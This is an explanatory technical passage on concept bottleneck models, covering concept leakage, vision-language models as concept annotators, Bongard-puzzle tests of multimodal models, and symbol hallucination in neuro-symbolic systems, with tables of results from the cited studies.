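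There are good reasons to expect better concepts from vision-language models than from training on labels alone. Captions distinguish pedestrians from red lights, which share the same label in stop-or-go data. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest that a model has to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape to match huge numbers of images with their captions, so pretraining may act like concept supervision and multi-task training combined. If the developer leaves the pretrained model unchanged, it is also never trained on the stop-or-go labels, so they cannot distort its concepts.

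A model can also supply the list of concepts. Usually the developer asks a language model for features that distinguish the classes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports some odd entries in published lists for recognising birds from photographs, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph of a bird shows none of these, but a model can still score each one and use the score.

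### Leakage

Even when a concept correctly describes an image, its score can carry information that its name does not convey. Suppose two equally common species of bird both have curved beaks, and "curved beak" is the model's only concept. The model gives it a score of 0.95 for every bird of species A and 0.85 for every bird of species B. The final layer computes 100 × (score − 0.90), which is 5 for A and −5 for B, and converts these values into probabilities of 99.3 and 0.7 percent that the bird belongs to species A. The model separates the species perfectly, but its explanation for both is "curved beak", which is true of every bird and so cannot distinguish the species. Rounding both scores to 1 would reduce accuracy to 50 percent.

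Researchers found such leakage soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) showed that soft scores, like those in the example, can encode information about the label that yes-or-no concepts cannot. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) reported that models trained on concepts and labels together encode more about the label than the concepts express. In some of their examples, the model's prediction of a concept such as leg colour depended on the whole bird.

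Long concept lists make leakage easier. Each CLIP score is essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding. If the embedding has 768 numbers, a linear layer can recover all 768 from the scores for 768 sufficiently different descriptions, whatever the descriptions mean, and then classify images as if there were no concepts in between. Consistent with this, Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists help models predict labels even when the concepts are meaningless. The published lists for birds have 370, 723 and at least 2,000 entries, compared with 112 in the standard human-annotated set. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier, so that accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant.

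### How much of the accuracy comes from the concepts

The standard bird data set, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues first trained classifiers on the true concepts, as a human annotator had recorded them for each photograph. The best one identified only 37.5 percent of the birds. They then trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which attaches a list of numbers to each concept and passes those lists to the classifier. To see how much of each model's accuracy came from the concept scores that a user would see, they froze the scores and trained a new linear classifier on them. The table shows the percentage of species identified:

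| Information used | Concept embedding model | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model normally uses | 67.5 | 58.2 |
| Concept scores only | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| Concept scores rounded to yes or no | 38.8 | 52.1 |

The concept embedding model relied heavily on information that its scores do not show. The bottleneck model lost little accuracy when restricted to its scores, and even its rounded scores identified far more birds than the true concepts did. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and a network may detect details that the worker missed. But a network can also recognise the species from the whole image and then output that species' typical concepts.

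The usual training labels encourage this. They give every photograph of a species the same concepts, including those out of view, and they agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels but let each concept score depend on only one small patch of the image, the share of species that a classifier could recover from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head, which is a good clue to its species.

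They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the scores would hardly notice that the evidence had disappeared.

### Good labels from poor concepts

These models all learned from human annotations. To find out what happens when a vision-language model supplies them, Debole and colleagues compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with four alternatives:

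- LaBo feeds CLIP's scores directly into a linear layer.
- LF-CBM trains a concept extractor to reproduce CLIP's scores.
- VLG-CBM trains an extractor on the objects that Grounding DINO finds.
- A simple baseline trains an extractor on LLaVA's yes-or-no answers.

Each model used the same human-written concept list. The tests used three data sets: Shapes3d, computer-generated scenes in which the model must detect a red pill-shaped object (42 concepts); CelebA, photographs of celebrities labelled by gender (39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses"); and CUB.

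Their leakage measure orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. It then trains one classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ true concepts, for every ℓ from 1 to the number of concepts k. If gap_ℓ is the first classifier's F1-score minus the second's, then

leakage = (1/(k·Z)) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z scales the maximum to 1. Concepts that have little to do with the label should not predict it well, so a large gap early in the order is suspicious.

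Disentanglement measures whether each predicted concept is informative about only one true concept. A score of 1 means it is, and 0 means it is equally informative about all of them.

The concept scores need some care. Debole and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50 percent, yet many of their figures are far lower. A later paper from the same group, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, gives much higher values for the same methods. The earlier numbers may come from a different measure, such as the area under a precision–recall curve, for which guessing would score only about 14 to 22 percent on these data sets. The table includes both, with all scores out of 100:

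| Data and model | Label F1 | Concepts (2025 figure) | Concepts (2026 AUC) | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, human annotations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 18 | 99 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 76 | 31 | 72 | 81 | 28 |
| Shapes3d, LF-CBM | 96 | 31 | 72 | 64 | 28 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 52 | 24 | 68 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapes3d, LLaVA baseline | 54 | 17 | – | 14 | 20 |
| CelebA, human annotations | 95 | 75 | 93 | 41 | 74 |
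| CelebA, LaBo | 97 | 38 | 66 | 42 | 28 |
| CelebA, LF-CBM | 99 | 41 | 68 | 53 | 29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 98 | 32 | 62 | 92 | 21 |
| CelebA, LLaVA baseline | 95 | 51 | – | 99 | 39 |
| CUB, human annotations | 69 | 91 | 97 | 10 | 75 |
| CUB, LaBo | 27 | 25 | 66 | 1 | 18 |
| CUB, LF-CBM | 68 | 25 | 45 | 1 | 19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 60 | 79 | 91 | 2 | 60 |
| CUB, LLaVA baseline | 66 | 43 | – | 2 | 27 |

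By either measure, LF-CBM has much worse concepts than the model with human annotations, but its label scores are about as good on all three data sets. On Shapes3d, the high leakage suggests that the worse concepts are a problem, since it means that supposedly irrelevant concepts helped to predict the label. A poor average concept score alone could be harmless there, because the average also covers walls and floors, while the label depends only on the object's colour and shape.

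On CelebA, the three models that learn from CLIP or Grounding DINO predict gender better than the one that learns from human annotations. Every model's full set of concept scores also predicts gender better than the true concepts do, so the scores must contain information that the 39 concept names leave out.

The near-zero leakage on CUB does not show that LF-CBM identifies species using the named concepts. LF-CBM ranks birds by those concepts slightly worse than chance, yet it identifies species about as well as the model with human annotations. The leakage measure counts only information beyond what the true concepts provide. If the researchers used the usual species-level labels, the full set of true concepts already identifies every species, so there is little additional information to count.

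### Where the annotations go wrong

Debole and colleagues also compared the machine annotations with the human ones. On Shapes3d, CLIP did best, with precision and recall of only about 30 percent. They suspect the scores were low because the computer-generated scenes look too unlike CLIP's training images, even though those images must have included plenty of colours and shapes. The concept list probably contributed too, because it distinguishes a "slightly big object" from a "big object" without defining either size.

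On CUB, Grounding DINO's annotations matched the species-level labels with 97 percent precision and 90 percent recall. This agreement may partly reflect what the model learned about how each species normally looks, because an annotator that reported only what each photograph shows would often disagree with those labels.

The LLaVA baseline has a more basic problem, which is that its prompt names the image's class before asking whether the image contains the concept. For birds, the model could answer from the species name without using the photograph. For celebrities, the class is the person's gender, which could influence an answer about lipstick or a goatee. This may help explain the baseline's leakage of 99 on CelebA, where those two concepts were among its most entangled. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the class out of the prompt.

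*Concepts Worth Having* proposes a fix that keeps the pretrained embeddings but gets the concept names from people. Experts annotate 340 images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in each new image from annotated images with similar embeddings. With CLIP embeddings, the concept F1-score on Shapes3d was 91, compared with 57 for the best of LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, although the experts had annotated only 0.71 percent of the training images. On photographs of skin lesions, it was 67, compared with 42. The embeddings therefore contained much of the necessary information, but matching them to text had failed to name the concepts correctly. A plain linear classifier did about as well as the Gaussian process in two of the eight comparisons.

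### Visual concepts in Bongard problems

CLIP and Grounding DINO are small compared with general-purpose models that can reason about images. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) tested eight of the larger models on 100 puzzles devised by Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them, such as triangles on one side and quadrangles on the other. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 43 puzzles. The study's 20 human participants solved about 47 of 99 on average, and the best solved 68.

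The researchers then gave the models the correct rule and asked which side each drawing belonged to. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve drawings correctly in only 30 puzzles. The test is strict, since a model that classified each drawing correctly 90 percent of the time would get all twelve right in only about 28 percent of puzzles. The errors are more informative than the score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered "clockwise" when asked which way a spiral turned. In another puzzle, the rule was about which side of a shape's cavity a small circle was on, but the answers depended on whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole picture.

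A model that stated the right rule could not always apply it. The model o1 solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts, but it also classified every drawing correctly and included the right rule in a list of possible hypotheses for only 14 of them. For most of its solutions, the stated rule is therefore weak evidence of what o1 detected in the drawings.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 44 puzzles, and 51 when it could also write programs to check candidate rules. When the researchers gave it the rule and ten labelled drawings, it classified 83.5 percent of the remaining drawings correctly. Its accuracy was 97 percent for rules about size and 74 percent for spatial rules. Writing programs raised its accuracy on spatial rules to 79 percent.

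Programs also let readers see which calculation produced an answer. However, the method adjusts a program's numerical thresholds to fit the ten labelled drawings and accepts the program if it classifies at least 90 percent of them correctly. A program for "elongated" could be accepted even if it measures another property that happens to separate the same ten drawings.

### Symbol hallucinations

A prompted general-purpose model can also replace the concept extractor in a neuro-symbolic system, with fixed rules deriving the answer from its output. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with systems that learn their concepts from labels, mainly one called Scallop. The trained systems were 11 to 31 percentage points more accurate at adding five handwritten digits, evaluating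 handwritten formulas and identifying plants from leaves. The prompted models were 39 points more accurate at working out family relationships from a text and 15 points more accurate at answering questions about CLEVR scenes.

Stein and colleagues then looked at cases that Scallop got right and a prompted Gemini model got wrong. If better concept recognition explained Scallop's advantage, its concepts in these cases should have been correct. They were correct in none of the family cases, 14 percent of the CLEVR cases and 16 percent of the leaf cases. In one family problem, Scallop reached the right answer by making up a claim that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

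The researchers call this symbol hallucination. Marconato and colleagues' overview describes it as a fault of prompted language models, but Stein and colleagues found it in the model trained on labels. The percentages cover only cases in which the prompted model failed, so they do not measure how often Scallop's concepts were wrong overall. The evidence for leaves is weaker than the rest because the people who judged the photographs often disagreed, especially about texture.

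The prompted model also made mistakes, such as reading an ambiguous handwritten 2 as a 1, but that mistake produced a wrong sum, which anyone checking the answers could notice. When the rules are fixed and the extractor has never trained on the labels, concept errors are more likely to cause wrong answers, because training has not adjusted the concepts to fit the labels. The trained system's higher accuracy on leaves came partly from wrong concepts that still led to correct labels.

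### What stronger models would change

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests. Even the 2026 studies used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or embeddings from models such as CLIP, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of concept accuracy for the general-purpose models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors than the rates above suggest, especially on simple shapes and colours. However, in the 2026 studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had difficulty with spatial relations, and matching CLIP embeddings to text still gave poor concepts for skin lesions.

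Leakage can persist even with better annotations. On CelebA, the model with human annotations had a leakage score of 41, about the same as LaBo's. Even if a perfect annotator labeled the training data, the extractor could give slightly different scores to images with the same concept, and the final layer could use the difference. Developers have to limit this in the model itself. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis and colleagues (2026) do this by limiting the number of concepts that contribute to each decision. They take their concepts from the internal features of an existing network, then use a multimodal language model to name them.

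### Whether these failures are reasoning shortcuts

Most of these failures are not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. VLG-CBM's poor concepts on Shapes3d led to poor labels. LF-CBM's concepts led to good labels, but its final layer learned its own rule, so it has at most a joint reasoning shortcut. Leakage is an equally good explanation because LF-CBM uses soft scores. The models that misjudged spirals had no labels to predict. In Scallop's family problem, the supplied rules could not derive the answer from the correct facts, so they were partly at fault. Scallop's errors on CLEVR are closer to reasoning shortcuts, because the program sometimes did not use an object whose size Scallop had misread.

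Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts of their own. The existing theory needs a defined set of concepts and an inference layer, and a general-purpose model has neither explicitly. In research on language models, "reasoning shortcut" also means matching keywords to answer a question that requires several facts.

An experiment on the driving task could show whether an extractor's concept errors come from pretraining or from training on stop-or-go labels. A developer would take a pretrained extractor, round its concepts to yes or no, apply the fixed stop-or-go rule, and compare the concepts with human annotations before and after label training. Pretraining does not change the rule, so the same 27 remappings still fit the labels. It can only change which remapping the extractor starts from and where training leads. If the extractor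 recognised pedestrians at first but reported them as red lights after training, while still making the right decisions, label training would have introduced a reasoning shortcut. If it confused the two from the start and still made every decision correctly, the confusion would fit the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut, but pretraining would have caused it.
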